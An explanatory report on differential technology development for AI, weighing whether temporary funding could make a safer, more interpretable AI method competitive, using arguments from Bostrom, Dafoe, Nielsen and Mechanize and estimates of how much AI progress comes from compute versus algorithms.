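# Can early support for safer AI methods win when computing power drives progress?

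## What differential technology development proposes

Differential technology development is a proposal for handling dangerous inventions by changing the order in which technologies arrive, or their relative speed, so that those that reduce risk come earlier or faster than those that increase it. The tools are ordinary ones: research grants, subsidies, regulation, and companies' own decisions about what to build. The philosopher Nick Bostrom named the idea in 2002. Its advocates now apply it mainly to synthetic biology and artificial intelligence, and the precedent they point to is clean energy, where governments supported solar power for decades before it became cheap. (Economists still argue over how much of the price fall that support caused.)

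### The idea since 2002

Bostrom (2002) argued in *Existential Risks* that nobody can reliably stop a feasible technology with large commercial potential, because the world has many independent powers and limited surveillance. An imperfectly enforced ban may be good enough for ozone-destroying chemicals, but it is nearly useless against a self-replicating machine, since one breach could be fatal. People can still influence timing, so Bostrom recommended slowing the "implementation of dangerous technologies" and speeding up that of helpful ones, above all any that make other technologies less hazardous. In biotechnology, that meant trying to develop vaccines, antiviral drugs and sensors before biological weapons.

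Bostrom's 2002 paper listed superintelligence, meaning a mind far more capable than any human one, among the technologies to speed up, which seems odd today. He reasoned that humanity would have to face its dangers at some point anyway, and that it could help with other threats, such as molecular nanotechnology. But he made an exception. If it turned out to matter that the first superintelligence came from "uploading" (copying a human brain into software) rather than from AI, it might be useful to develop nanotechnology first, because it would make uploading easier. This exception is an early example of considering a different route to the same capability.

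In the 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom argued that funding affects when a technology appears, who develops it and in what circumstances, and that these matter even if the technology will be built eventually. He was answering the objection that steering is futile because somebody will build any technology that can exist. He called this idea the technological completion conjecture, which holds that unless research effectively stops, people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could give them. He also noticed that researchers who call funding cuts futile almost never say the same about funding increases, although the argument would apply equally well. *Differential technological development*, a primer on the Effective Altruism Forum, collects these passages.

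The 2002 version of the principle referred to slowing and speeding the "implementation" of technologies, but by the time of Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the word was "development". "Implementation" suits the solar precedent better, because engineers had working silicon solar cells in the 1950s and the decades of effort after that went largely into making them cheap and installing them. Other writers extended the idea beyond technology. According to a guide to the terms written for Convergence Analysis, a research group, Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon proposed "differential intellectual progress", under which work on the scientific and philosophical problems of AI safety should outpace work on AI capability.

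Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues gave the idea its fullest academic treatment in *Differential technology development* (2022). They asked governments and funders to look across a portfolio of technologies, find those that reduce the risks of others, and influence the order in which they arrive. To do this, people must be able to foresee roughly what a technology will do and to change when it arrives. They concluded only that both are "sometimes viable". The original 2022 abstract added that the approach may help even late in the spread of a harmful technology, which matters for AI because it is already in wide use. They seem to have become slightly less ambitious for the idea as they revised it. They first called it a "responsible innovation principle", then a "consideration", and finally published it in a peer-reviewed journal under another name, in *Risk-sensitive innovation* (2024).

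Slowing a risky technology is a separate option from speeding up a safer one. In a later chapter, *Differential Technology Development*, Anders Sandberg, a co-author of the 2022 paper, reviewed past bans and found that they tend to work when a technology needs large, expensive and visible infrastructure, or when few people want it. They tend to fail when demand is strong and the technology can be developed cheaply out of sight. Advanced AI needs enormous data centers, which favors a ban, but strong demand for it would make a ban harder to sustain. *Technology Speed Limits* (2026), which models how fast to scale up a technology that may prove harmful, adds an economic case for delay. In one extension of the model, people find remedies at a rate that falls, or at best holds steady, as the technology grows, so going slowly gives them time to find remedies while the problem is still small. The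 paper describes this view as widespread among frontier labs, the companies that build the most advanced AI.

Most advocates still prefer speeding up beneficial technologies to slowing down harmful ones, because researchers fight funding cuts but welcome new money. Sandberg adds that holding a technology back requires nearly every actor capable of developing it to abstain, whereas a single willing funder can start a project on a safer one.

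The proposal assumes that people can tell which technologies are safer. Nielsen (2024), in *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, doubts that they reliably can. For example, a missile shield protects the country that owns it, but may also tempt that country to strike first. Bostrom's 2002 list of risk-reducing technologies included surveillance, which Nielsen expects to increase risk by default. He sees no such difficulty in classifying flame-retardant building materials or aircraft safety engineering as safer. Long-run effects make the classification harder, so he advises having independent people regularly re-evaluate which technologies count as safer.

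### Safeguards, defences and substitutes

Sandbrink and colleagues sort risk-reducing technologies by how they relate to the risky technology. Safety technologies modify it, defensive technologies reduce the harm it can do without changing it, and substitutes deliver similar benefits with less risk. For coal power, equipment that captures carbon dioxide at the plant is a safety technology, sea walls against rising water are a defensive technology, and solar panels are a substitute.

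The boundaries between these categories are imprecise. Sandberg classes seat belts and airbags as defence, even though they are part of the car. *Beyond Defensive Technology*, a post on the forum LessWrong, also classes work that makes AI models harder to manipulate as defence, although the 2022 definitions would make it a safety technology. The distinctions are still worth keeping in AI, because "making AI safer" can mean any of three aims, and each requires something different from AI companies.

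The most familiar aim is to add safeguards to the AI that companies already make, such as training a chatbot to refuse requests for help with a weapon. These add-ons make the existing technology safer but leave it in place. Much official advice is of this kind. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) favors "defence in depth", which means layering several safeguards so that no single failure is decisive. It also discusses safety cases, which makers of aircraft and medical devices already have to produce. A safety case is a structured argument in which a developer identifies the hazards, models how they could play out and evaluates the mitigations. The report warns that a safety case can miss an important risk. Safety cases also take the basic design of the AI largely as given.

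A second aim is to build defences in the world around AI. If an AI system helps someone design a dangerous virus, a company that makes DNA to order can check the requested sequence and refuse to produce it. This check works no matter which AI the customer used or whether its developer cared about safety. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, has promoted such a program as "def/acc", for defensive acceleration. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) is pessimistic about relying on defences because they would have to work in every relevant domain, against every weapon of mass destruction, though it grants that they could remove some of the risks.

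The remaining aim is to replace risky AI with a different kind. A hospital might use a neural network to predict which patients will get worse, and no doctor can follow how it reaches a score. A short formula that adds up points for age, pulse and blood pressure can also make this prediction, and a nurse can check it by hand. If the formula predicts as well, the hospital loses nothing by switching. A substitute for a much broader system, one that writes software and answers questions on any subject, would have to do all of that too, at a price people will pay.

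Replacement is the hardest of the three and the main concern here. An AI company can add a filter without changing its business, and a DNA manufacturer can screen orders without any AI company's permission. But a substitute succeeds only if developers abandon something that works and that they have already paid for. Sandberg writes that research is most likely to solve a problem when it improves a standardized technical core that already exists, while entirely new tools may take too long or never spread. This is discouraging for substitutes, which may have to supply their own core, whereas safeguards can build on today's AI.

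A substitute is attractive because safety would be part of its design. Sandberg cites the security engineers' maxim that security should be built in, not bolted on, and notes that safety features added late in a project often do little. One risk of a safer design is that people may use a technology more when it is less harmful, as *Beyond Defensive Technology* points out about weapons.

Advocates also use the clean-energy precedent to support a different kind of work. Solar power is a substitute for fossil fuels, whereas Sandberg mostly recommends speeding up research on making powerful AI systems safe before they arrive. In practice, much of that research consists of safeguards for the existing kind of AI, which makes it more like carbon capture. The success of solar panels is evidence about whether a cleaner technology can replace an existing one, and much weaker evidence about whether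 add-ons will work.

### What a substitute would have to displace

Modern AI systems are neural networks, which are long sequences of simple arithmetic whose result depends on adjustable numbers called parameters. The largest networks have hundreds of billions of parameters or more. Training sets the parameters automatically. A computer gives the network an example, such as a passage of text with the next word hidden, and compares the network's prediction with the real word. It then calculates how a small change in each parameter would have reduced the error, and shifts all of them slightly in that direction. After an enormous number of repetitions, the predictions become good. Developers then usually train the network further on tasks where people or automatic checks score its answers. The resulting system can be very capable, but because its engineers specified the training procedure and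 not the finished mechanism, they cannot easily tell why it behaves as it does. Much of the interest in safer designs comes from this difficulty.

Compute is the amount of calculation that this takes, usually counted in floating-point operations, each of which is one addition or multiplication of two numbers. For the standard kind of language model there is a handy approximation:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training text. The 6 is there because, for each token, training takes about two operations per parameter to produce a guess and about four to work out the corrections. A network with 100 billion parameters and 2 trillion tokens of text therefore needs about 1.2 × 10²⁴ operations. A chip that performs 400 trillion useful operations a second would take about 95 years. Ten thousand such chips, working together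 with no loss of efficiency, would take three and a half days, which is why developers buy thousands of chips. Running the finished system also uses compute.

Scaling laws describe what the extra compute buys. Researchers train a series of networks of increasing size, measure how badly each one predicts text it has not seen, and fit a curve to the results. A common form is

L = E + k × C⁻ᵇ

where L is the prediction error, E is the part of it that no amount of compute removes, and k and b are constants that come from the fit. Take b = 0.15, a plausible value for language models. Ten times the compute then cuts the removable part of the error by about 29 percent, and halving it takes about a hundred times the compute. Those are steep costs. They are also predictable ones, so a company can estimate from small experiments what a very expensive network will achieve before paying for it. The curves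 are regularities in data and could bend. Each one also belongs to a particular way of building AI, and a different way will have a curve of its own.

The dominant method is to build large neural networks and train them on ever more compute. Most of the field's money, chips, software and trained engineers now support it. Sandberg lists advantages that a technology can gain by arriving first: a head start in investment, the power to set standards, and users whom later rivals struggle to win over. The dominant method has these advantages, and its developers can also improve it by spending more on compute, even without new ideas.

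### The question in testable form

In this report, a way of building or training AI is safety-favoring if it makes the system easier to understand, verify or correct than the dominant method does. Its safety penalty is how many times more compute it needs to match the dominant method's performance, so a penalty of 1 means it needs no extra compute. At a penalty of 10, a developer who switches gets the performance the dominant method would reach with a tenth of the compute, which on the curve above leaves about 41 percent more removable error. Few companies would accept that while their competitors kept using the dominant method.

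A government or a philanthropist could cover the difference for as long as the penalty lasts, but that would be a permanent subsidy. Solar power inspires the hope that early money, and the use it pays for, will shrink the penalty until the money is no longer needed. By this test, the support succeeds only if developers keep choosing the method after the payments stop because it serves them better. If they would have adopted it anyway, the support was unnecessary. The question is when temporary early support can make a safety-favoring method the one that developers choose unaided.

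## The dispute over whether AI can be steered to a safer design

One answer is that such support can never work, because people have very little say in which technologies win. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) defend a strong version of this view in *The future of AI is already written*. They founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all work. They compare humanity to a stream that reaches the valley floor whatever barriers people put in its way, and argue that because of physical limits and economic incentives, "humanity will develop roughly the same technologies, in roughly the same order". They write about whether AI will replace workers or only assist them, and do not discuss designs that are easier to understand or correct. But if nobody can change the order in which technologies arrive, differential technology development cannot work for any kind of AI.

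They also write that barriers can delay a technology. This concession is significant because Bostrom's proposal only asked for a change in timing. If governments can hold one technology back by five years while its rival goes ahead, they can sometimes change which one arrives first.

### What simultaneous invention shows

The main evidence for a fixed order is that separate inventors often reach the same result at about the same time. In 1886, Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently discovered the process now used to smelt the world's aluminum. Frank Whittle and Hans von Ohain first ran their jet engines about a month apart in 1937. Lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for nearly identical telephones on the same day. Barnett and colleagues add a case from AI. They estimate that enough compute to train a model like GPT-4 first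 became available around 2020, and OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022.

These cases are good evidence that an invention rarely depends on one inventor, but much weaker evidence about which of two rival designs comes first. Suppose that 20 teams are working on method A and each has a 10 percent chance of success in a given year, while a single team with the same chance works on method B. The chance that at least one team finds A within the year is 88 percent, and the chance that at least two do is 61 percent, so A would look inevitable. If a funder paid five of A's teams to move to B, A's chance would fall only to 79 percent, while B's would rise from 10 to 47 percent. In this example, simultaneous discoveries would be common, yet funding would have a large effect on when B arrived.

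The example assumes that B works and is no harder to find than A. Barnett and colleagues would dispute that, because they think a problem often has only one efficient solution. Hall and Héroult did find the same method, which fits that view. Testing it requires cases where two workable designs competed for the same job and one got early help. Nuclear reactors, where early backing may have locked in one design, are a better test than the telephone. Even then, the date of invention matters less than the following decades, when engineers refine one design and neglect the other.

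Barnett and colleagues also point to civilizations that developed apart. The Aztecs and the Spanish both had irrigation, street grids and tax officials when they met in 1519. Luke Drago, in *Technocalvinism*, replies that the Aztecs put wheels on children's toys but never used them for transport. The usual explanation is that they had no suitable draft animals. Drago objects that people can push carts, and that the Incas had llamas but loaded goods onto the animals' backs. Whatever the reason, a society can know about an invention and leave it unused for centuries, which is a problem for the claim that useful technologies spread as soon as they can. The example gives less support to the idea that people can steer technology, because there is no sign that the Aztecs decided against the wheel, and they had no neighbors with carts to compete against.

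### How competition limits the choice

Allan Dafoe, who directs frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind, thinks competition explains when people can choose which technologies to use. He wrote a thesis on technological determinism, the view that technology develops by its own logic and shapes society. In 2025 he told the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organization, that scholars who study single decisions tend to conclude that people shape technology, while those who study long periods tend to see trends that nobody controls. Dafoe accepts both findings. In his view, a group can adopt whatever technology it likes for a while, but if a rival gains an economic or military advantage from a different choice, the group must eventually copy that choice or lose resources to the rival.

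Dafoe's main example is Japan under the Tokugawa shoguns. By his account, the government brought the gunmakers together and paid them not to make guns, and the country fell far behind in weapons for about two centuries. It could stay behind that long because an island is hard to invade. In 1853 an American squadron arrived with steamships and cannon. Japan then went through 15 years of upheaval and began learning Western industry as fast as it could. Dafoe also cites the historian Thomas Hughes on British electricity. Local power plants suited British ideas of local control, and the country kept them until around the Second World War, when their cost became too high and it moved to a national grid.

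For AI, this means a safer design can survive as long as its safety penalty is small or its users are sheltered from rivals. A company that is well ahead might tolerate a penalty of 1.2 for years, but it would have to be very far ahead to tolerate a penalty of 10. AI companies also have nothing like the sea that sheltered Japan. Measuring how large the penalty is, and whether it grows or shrinks as developers use more compute, would therefore settle the matter.

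Dafoe also doubts that people can see far enough ahead to steer, since they would have to identify two workable paths and predict where each leads. Finding even one workable next step is hard, and anyone who can do it could build a very good business. He also suspects that people exaggerate path dependence, the tendency of research and adoption to follow past research and adoption. Some claim that electric cars or solar power would have succeeded much earlier with more investment, but Dafoe thinks the technologies' costs and benefits usually mattered more than early choices.

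He also uses AI as an example. Researchers had the basic ideas for training neural networks long before those ideas had much effect, because compute was too expensive. Once it became cheap, any doctoral student could experiment, so somebody would have made the breakthroughs soon anyway. This is a strong argument that the price of compute determines when breakthroughs happen. It does not show which method will make the best use of that compute, since the same student could also try a safer one.

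Even so, Dafoe considers differential technology development very important and says it underlies the whole field of AI safety. He compares the field to inventing the seatbelt before the car. But a seatbelt is an add-on, so the comparison gives little encouragement to those who want to replace the dominant method.

### Whether solar power is a precedent

Barnett and colleagues say that nuclear power was easy to restrict because coal, oil, gas and hydroelectric dams do the same job about as well and nearly as cheaply. Nuclear weapons had no such substitute, so many countries built them despite efforts to stop their spread. By this reasoning, governments could restrict risky AI if a safer kind did the same work at nearly the same cost. People still disagree about whether anyone can produce such a substitute on purpose.

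Drago answers that people have already done this with solar and wind power, which were poor substitutes for coal until governments and investors paid to improve them, and which now compete on price. He says renewables make up close to half of electricity production, which is about right for the European Union but too high for the world, where the share is nearer a third. He also accuses Mechanize of making a claim that nothing could refute, because if people hold a technology back, Mechanize can always say that it offered no decisive advantage. That is a fair complaint about explanations given afterwards. Mechanize could address it by predicting a number in advance, such as the highest safety penalty at which companies would adopt a safer method.

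Drago's other precedents are mixed. The Apollo program put people on the Moon decades before the market would have, and it gave the makers of integrated circuits an early, steady customer. The circuits went on to sell without NASA's help, but the Moon landings ended in 1972, when the government stopped paying for them. Drago also counts the AI boom as an example of steering, since OpenAI began as a nonprofit with a billion-dollar pledge from donors who expected no return. That money may well have made today's AI arrive sooner, but it sped up a method that private investors later rushed to fund, whereas a safer substitute may start at a disadvantage.

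The handicap worries several AI safety researchers who have debated this strategy. Even if history is not fixed, they doubt that anyone can make a substitute built on different principles competitive enough, and they expect the same effort to achieve more in safeguards, defences or regulation. One of their examples is the billiard ball, which manufacturers used to carve from ivory. A wish to spare elephants may have been part of the reason for seeking a replacement, but plastic won because it was far cheaper. Solar panels would be a similar case if they became cheap mainly through general progress in technology, because the subsidies would then have made little difference.

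Doubters then argued that solar power supplies only about 2 percent of the world's energy. Defenders of the precedent replied that renewables, including hydroelectric dams, produce around 40 percent of the European Union's electricity. Both numbers can be right, since electricity is only part of energy use and Europe is ahead of most of the world. But neither shows what would have happened without the subsidies, and many of the dams are older than climate policy. To judge the subsidies' effect, one has to estimate how much of the fall in solar prices was due to policy.

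The doubters prefer nuclear power, which already works, and geoengineering, which would cool the planet directly. They say such approaches have a better record of solving problems. Neither has solved climate change, so the example does little to support their claim.

A safer technology can also win without matching its rival on price, because governments can require it. They often require products to be safer even when that makes them more expensive, and many have banned leaded petrol and asbestos. A safer AI method could therefore replace the dominant one without beating it unaided, if it were good enough for a government to require and that government believed the danger was real and was willing to bear the cost.

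### Who pays for safety, and who decides

Nielsen thinks Bostrom dismissed bans too quickly. An imperfect ban can still be worth having, just as house locks are worth having even though they won't stop a determined burglar. Opposition to nuclear power seems to have stopped or delayed some kinds of reactor without an outright ban, by making them too expensive to develop. So a technology's commercial potential depends partly on public opinion and law, and a government can narrow the commercial gap between a risky technology and a safer one by making the risky one more expensive.

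Nielsen also explains why some safety improvements need no special support. When the de Havilland Comet, the first commercial jet airliner, suffered a series of crashes, its sales never recovered, and other manufacturers quickly learned to build safer planes. Passengers could see the danger and bore it themselves. Nielsen calls this a safety loop. It works poorly when the harm falls on third parties, takes years to appear, or is hard to measure.

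The distinction matters for AI because "safer" covers both kinds of harm. A hospital has its own reasons to pay for a model that its doctors can check, since a wrong prediction hurts its patients and may lead to a lawsuit. No customer has much reason to pay extra to lower a small risk of catastrophe that everybody shares. Temporary support is therefore most likely to work where buyers also want the property that makes a system safer, because they will keep paying for it after the support ends. If only third parties benefit, the method will probably need permanent regulation or funding. Comparing how readily companies adopt the two kinds of method could test this.

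Nielsen's deeper objection is political. Differential technology development assumes that the problems technology causes should be solved with more technology, and this shifts power toward the people who understand and build it. He finds that its supporters resemble advocates of almost unlimited technological progress more than either group might like. Other people have little control over technology, which is mostly imposed on them. Measuring compute can't answer this objection, because a program to replace the dominant kind of AI could succeed completely and still leave a few experts and funders to decide for everyone which risks count.

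### What a trial would cost

AI researchers know roughly what it costs to train a model of a given size, whereas nobody in the 1970s could have said what it would cost to make solar panels competitive. Training the network described earlier, with 100 billion parameters and 2 trillion tokens of text, takes about 830,000 hours of chip time, or about $1.7 million if renting a chip costs $2 an hour. A method with a safety penalty of 10 would need about $17 million to match it. A philanthropist could pay for either, although a real research program would need many such runs.

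A useful trial would train both kinds of system at several sizes and compare how much compute each needs to reach the same performance. Researchers can predict the cost of such a trial but not its result. A method that does well at a small size may fall behind at a larger one, so one small-scale success proves little. Some proposals are not developed enough to test this way. Researchers who want a safer kind of AI disagree about whether to make small changes to today's systems or start again from a new mathematical theory, and nobody can estimate the cost of a training run for a theory that has no working program yet.

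Supporters also argue that this research should be funded so that a company that sees worrying behavior in its own AI has a tested alternative to switch to. With nothing else to sell, the company would have to stop if it took the warning seriously. An alternative with a moderate penalty might therefore be worth having even if no company would choose it in ordinary times, provided that it kept up with advances in AI. One that had not improved in three years would be little use in an emergency.

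Drago hopes that use will close whatever gap remains. He wants companies to build AI that assists people. He expects its many individual customers to give developers faster feedback than a few large firms could, so that it improves quickly and gets cheaper, as solar panels did. But an assistant can run on the same opaque neural network as a system that replaces workers, in which case each sale would pay for improvements to the dominant method. Developers can only improve a safety-favoring method with feedback from its own users, and it will have few while its penalty is high.

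## How much of AI progress comes from computing power

Researchers could reduce a safer method's penalty by improving the method, but how much this would help depends on what has driven AI progress so far. Developers can improve AI by buying more compute or by finding methods that do more with the same compute. If most past gains came from new methods, a funder could hope to eliminate the penalty by paying for research, but if most came from compute, the safer method would also have to make good use of ever larger amounts of it.

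### Measuring methods in compute

Researchers usually measure a new method's improvement by its compute-equivalent gain, which is how many times as much compute the older method would need to match its performance. If an old method takes 3 × 10²⁰ operations to reach a certain prediction error and a new one takes 10²⁰, the new method has a gain of 3. A safety penalty of 3 means the safer method needs three times as much compute to match the dominant one, so the dominant method has a compute-equivalent gain of 3 over it.

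The ratio can change with scale. If the old method needs 3 times as much compute as the new one to reach modest performance but 30 times as much to reach high performance, the new method is a scale-dependent improvement, and a developer with a small budget will see little of its benefit.

Most later work starts from the estimate in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024). The paper fits a scaling law to the prediction errors of about 230 language models from 2012 to 2023 on a few standard collections of text. In this law, every parameter and every word of training text counts for a little more each year. In the best fit, the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, with a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 5 to 14 months.

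At that rate, efficiency would have grown 22,000-fold from 2014 to 2023. The compute that developers used for training grew about a million-fold over the same period. Compute therefore supplied 58 percent of the combined 22-billion-fold growth, measured on a logarithmic scale because the two factors multiply. Ho and colleagues also estimated how much each factor had reduced prediction error. They attributed 60 to 95 percent of the reduction to larger models and datasets, and 5 to 40 percent to better algorithms.

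They were cautious about the 22,000 figure. No two models in their data differ in efficiency by nearly that much, and they warned that some improvements might work only at large scale, a possibility their equation did not allow for.

*Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (Whitfill, 2025) identifies another problem, which is that companies choose how much data and compute to use after seeing how good their algorithms are. If the companies with the best algorithms also use the most data, some of the gain from algorithms is attributed to data, and the estimate of algorithmic progress is too low. If companies with better algorithms use less data because they can lead the market without more, the estimate is too high. In the paper's simulations, a true rate of 45 percent a year could be estimated as 16.5 percent or 93 percent, depending on which pattern held.

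Whitfill's tentative evidence favors the second possibility. In controlled experiments, the exponent that describes how fast error falls with more data is about 0.37, while Ho and colleagues' fit gave about 0.04. The rate of progress is calculated by dividing by this exponent, so their estimate of the rate might be about nine times too high. Because progress compounds, applying that correction to the whole estimate would reduce it from 22,000-fold to about threefold. Whitfill calls this a first-pass argument, and Ho and colleagues had attributed the low exponent to the size of the models in their data. Whitfill recommends running experiments in which the researchers set both the method and the compute.

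### Gains that appear only at scale

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) ran experiments of this kind to try to find the individual inventions that would add up to the earlier estimate. They give that estimate as a 22,000-fold gain between 2012 and 2023, a period in which compute grew by seven orders of magnitude.

They began with ablations, in which researchers remove or replace one component at a time and measure how much worse the model performs. They took a small modern Transformer, the kind of network behind nearly all current language models, and swapped in older versions of its parts, such as the rule for adjusting parameters and the way the network keeps track of word order. They then measured how much more compute it needed to reach the same error. Most of the modern parts reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of 2.

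The gains also overlapped. Multiplying the separate results together predicts a 21.7-fold advantage over an LSTM, the leading kind of language network before 2017, which reads text one word at a time and carries a running memory. The measured advantage of the complete modern Transformer was 7.9-fold. Even with generous allowances from other studies for better data and for inventions that the team did not test, the total at small scale stayed under 100-fold, which leaves a gap of about 290-fold to explain. (It is also well above threefold, so Whitfill's correction is probably too large if applied in full.)

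The team then trained LSTMs and Transformers at a range of sizes and fitted a curve to each. Error above the irreducible minimum fell in proportion to C^−0.067 for the LSTM and C^−0.093 for the Transformer, where C is compute. The difference looks slight, but it means that the Transformer's compute-equivalent gain grows with the compute spent on it:

gain ∝ C^(0.093/0.067 − 1) ≈ C^0.39

Every tenfold increase in compute multiplies the advantage by about 2.4. In the experiments, the gain was 7.9-fold at an easy performance target and 29-fold at a harder one. Removing the Transformer's post-2017 refinements left its exponent almost unchanged, at 0.089, so those refinements help about equally at every scale tested.

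The gain from changing how developers divide their compute between parameters and training text also depends on scale. Under a 2020 rule named after the researcher Jared Kaplan, a developer with 100 times the compute would make the network about 29 times larger and use only 3.5 times as much text. The 2022 "Chinchilla" rule raises both about tenfold. The two rules give similar results for small networks but differ more for large ones. Gundlach and colleagues calculated this gain from published formulas instead of measuring it.

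Extending everything to 1.3 × 10²² operations, their figure for 2023 budgets, gives a total gain of 3,360-fold since the LSTM:

| Change | Gain at 2023 compute | Share of the total, in logarithms |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to Transformer | 352-fold | 72% |
| Kaplan rule to Chinchilla rule | 3.7-fold | 16% |
| Improvements treated as independent of scale | 2.6-fold | 12% |

The two scale-dependent changes thus supply 88 percent of the gain. Ho and colleagues had credited the Transformer with a roughly sevenfold gain, or a fifth of all algorithmic progress. Historical data can look the same whether progress comes from a steady stream of inventions or from a single invention that yields larger gains each year as computing budgets grow. Those budgets did grow steadily. Gundlach and colleagues use an estimate by Sevilla and Roldán, of the research group Epoch AI, that the training compute of notable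 models rose 4.1-fold a year.

In their account, the rate of progress also depends on which model is the baseline. A series of ever larger Transformers of the newest design improves by about 63 percent a year relative to the LSTM, but its advantage over an ordinary Transformer stays constant at twofold.

### How far the extrapolation holds

The Transformers in these experiments had 1.6 million to 29 million parameters, while leading models have hundreds of billions or more. The final runs took three days on eight 2017-design graphics processors. The study's conclusions about 2023 therefore all depend on extrapolating two trend lines across about five orders of magnitude. If the gap between the two exponents were 25 percent narrower or wider, the total gain would be 485-fold or 35,860-fold. Researchers have also spent years learning to tune large Transformers and very little time tuning large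 LSTMs, so a better-tuned LSTM might close some of the gap with Transformers. However, the same two changes accounted for most of the gain in every version the study tested.

Gundlach and colleagues' classification of the smaller improvements is less certain. They treat the mixture-of-experts design, in which each word passes through only a few of a network's many parts, as a constant twofold gain. *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026), by Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, cites two studies in which the gain grows with compute. One found a 7-fold gain at 10²² operations, and the other found a 20-fold gain at only 10²⁰. The studies disagree about the size of the gain, but both suggest that Gundlach and colleagues understate how much progress depends on scale.

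Forethought also calculated how much slower progress would have been if compute had not grown, using an earlier version of the study with figures that ran to 2025. Efficiency rose 21,400-fold on the actual path of compute, doubling about every 7 months. At a fixed 10¹⁸ operations, it would have risen 155-fold, doubling about every 13 months. Nearly all of that 155-fold gain came from the one-time switch to Transformers.

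The largest omission is training data, on which Gundlach and colleagues ran no experiments. Millidge argued in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) that better data explains most of what people had been calling algorithmic progress, although he thought that advances in the algorithms themselves were starting to matter more. Patel and Han tested this in *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026) by pairing each year's published training recipe with each year's public text collection, from 2019 to 2025. At 10¹⁹ operations, six years of improvement gave a 12-fold gain from data and a 3.7-fold gain from recipes. Changing both together gave a gain of 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over the whole period.

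Patel and Han think work on network design mattered mainly because it made it possible to use large amounts of compute, by stopping training runs from becoming unstable or running out of memory. They also suspect that the advantage of carefully filtered data shrinks as models grow, because large models have enough capacity to absorb mediocre text.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) give a much larger figure in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. They write that the training compute needed to match the prediction error of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, fell 700-fold by 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year. This would count against a purely compute-driven account of progress, because a developer could match GPT-2 with less compute every year. But they state the number in a footnote and do not derive it. Elsewhere they summarize Gundlach and colleagues' findings as 1.5-fold a year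 at small scale and 2.5-fold at the frontier. At 1.5-fold a year, the gain over seven years would be only 17-fold, close to what Patel and Han measured. The two results use different tests of performance, so the 700-fold figure may still be right for prediction error, but it is weak evidence.

### Reinforcement learning and longer reasoning

All these measurements concern pre-training, the stage in which a network learns to predict text. Since 2024, much of the improvement in leading models has come from reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success. Models trained this way write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, which uses more compute per answer. *RL Environments and RL for Science*, by the chip industry analysis firm SemiAnalysis, reports that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same pre-trained model,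 GPT-4o, and that for 18 months the company's gains came only from the later stages of training.

Anson Ho, first author on the 2024 estimate, tried to include these stages in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026). His best guess was that the training compute needed for a given capability falls tenfold a year, with an 80 percent chance that the true figure is between twofold and 50-fold. He added that his guess could change from day to day. Published estimates range from 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year, mostly because companies no longer disclose how much compute they use. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), one of the broadest attempts, put many tests on a common scale but had too few models to check whether the gains depended on compute.

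Agreement between estimates can also mislead. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) argues that three well-known estimates, with halving times of 8, 6 and 7½ months, match by coincidence. Two concern the cost of training a model, while the third concerns the cost of running one, which has fallen for different reasons.

For reasoning models, Ho's review cites a gain on science and mathematics tests equivalent to using about 10 times as much training compute. Part of that gain comes from using more compute when the model runs instead of during training. Performance on such tests tends to rise by the same amount each time the reasoning gets several times longer, so here too each equal improvement requires several times more compute.

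Gundlach and colleagues measured how the Transformer's benefit changes with scale, but nobody has yet done the same for reinforcement learning. Forethought expects the benefit of reinforcement learning to grow with scale, because a model must sometimes succeed at a task before training can reinforce the success, and small models fail too often for that. Ho, however, notes that capabilities rose quickly in the year before he wrote without much growth in training compute, and he thinks better data explains this more easily than scale does.

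AI companies know their own budgets but publish little that would show how much of AI progress comes from computing power. Some of their figures concern AI's help with research, which could speed up progress without a larger training budget. Cunningham and colleagues cite OpenAI's report in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run AI on its own coding work had grown 100-fold in six months. They also cite Anthropic's report that its engineers each merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024.

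Neither figure shows how much faster the models improved as a result. In a rough calculation, Cunningham and colleagues found that progress would speed up by itself, with no growth in compute or staff, if each one-point rise in a standard index of AI capability made research at least 15 percent more productive. They estimated the actual gain at 9 percent by taking at face value a survey in which Anthropic's engineers reported a fourfold speed-up, which is probably too generous.

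Spending on compute has not slowed. Anthropic's is growing about fourfold a year and OpenAI's about threefold, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work* in November 2026.

### The sense in which compute drives progress

"Mostly compute-driven" is a fair description of progress in language-model pre-training up to 2023. Assuming million-fold growth in compute, replacing Ho and colleagues' 22,000-fold algorithmic gain with the 3,360-fold gain that Gundlach and colleagues reconstructed raises compute's share of the total only from 58 to 63 percent. The extreme values for the algorithmic gain, 485-fold and 35,860-fold, give compute shares of 69 and 57 percent. The interpretation of the remaining, algorithmic share does change. If most of the algorithmic gain came from methods that are effective at scale, most of it would not have occurred without the growth in compute.

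But the money bought so much only because a good method was available. On the fitted curves, a million-fold increase in compute removes about 60 percent of an LSTM's reducible error and 72 percent of a Transformer's. An LSTM would need a roughly 200-million-fold increase to match the Transformer. Because the improvement depends on compute and the Transformer together, it can't be cleanly divided into a share for each. For the period since 2023, when reinforcement learning and purchased data became important, nobody has good enough evidence to assign shares at all.

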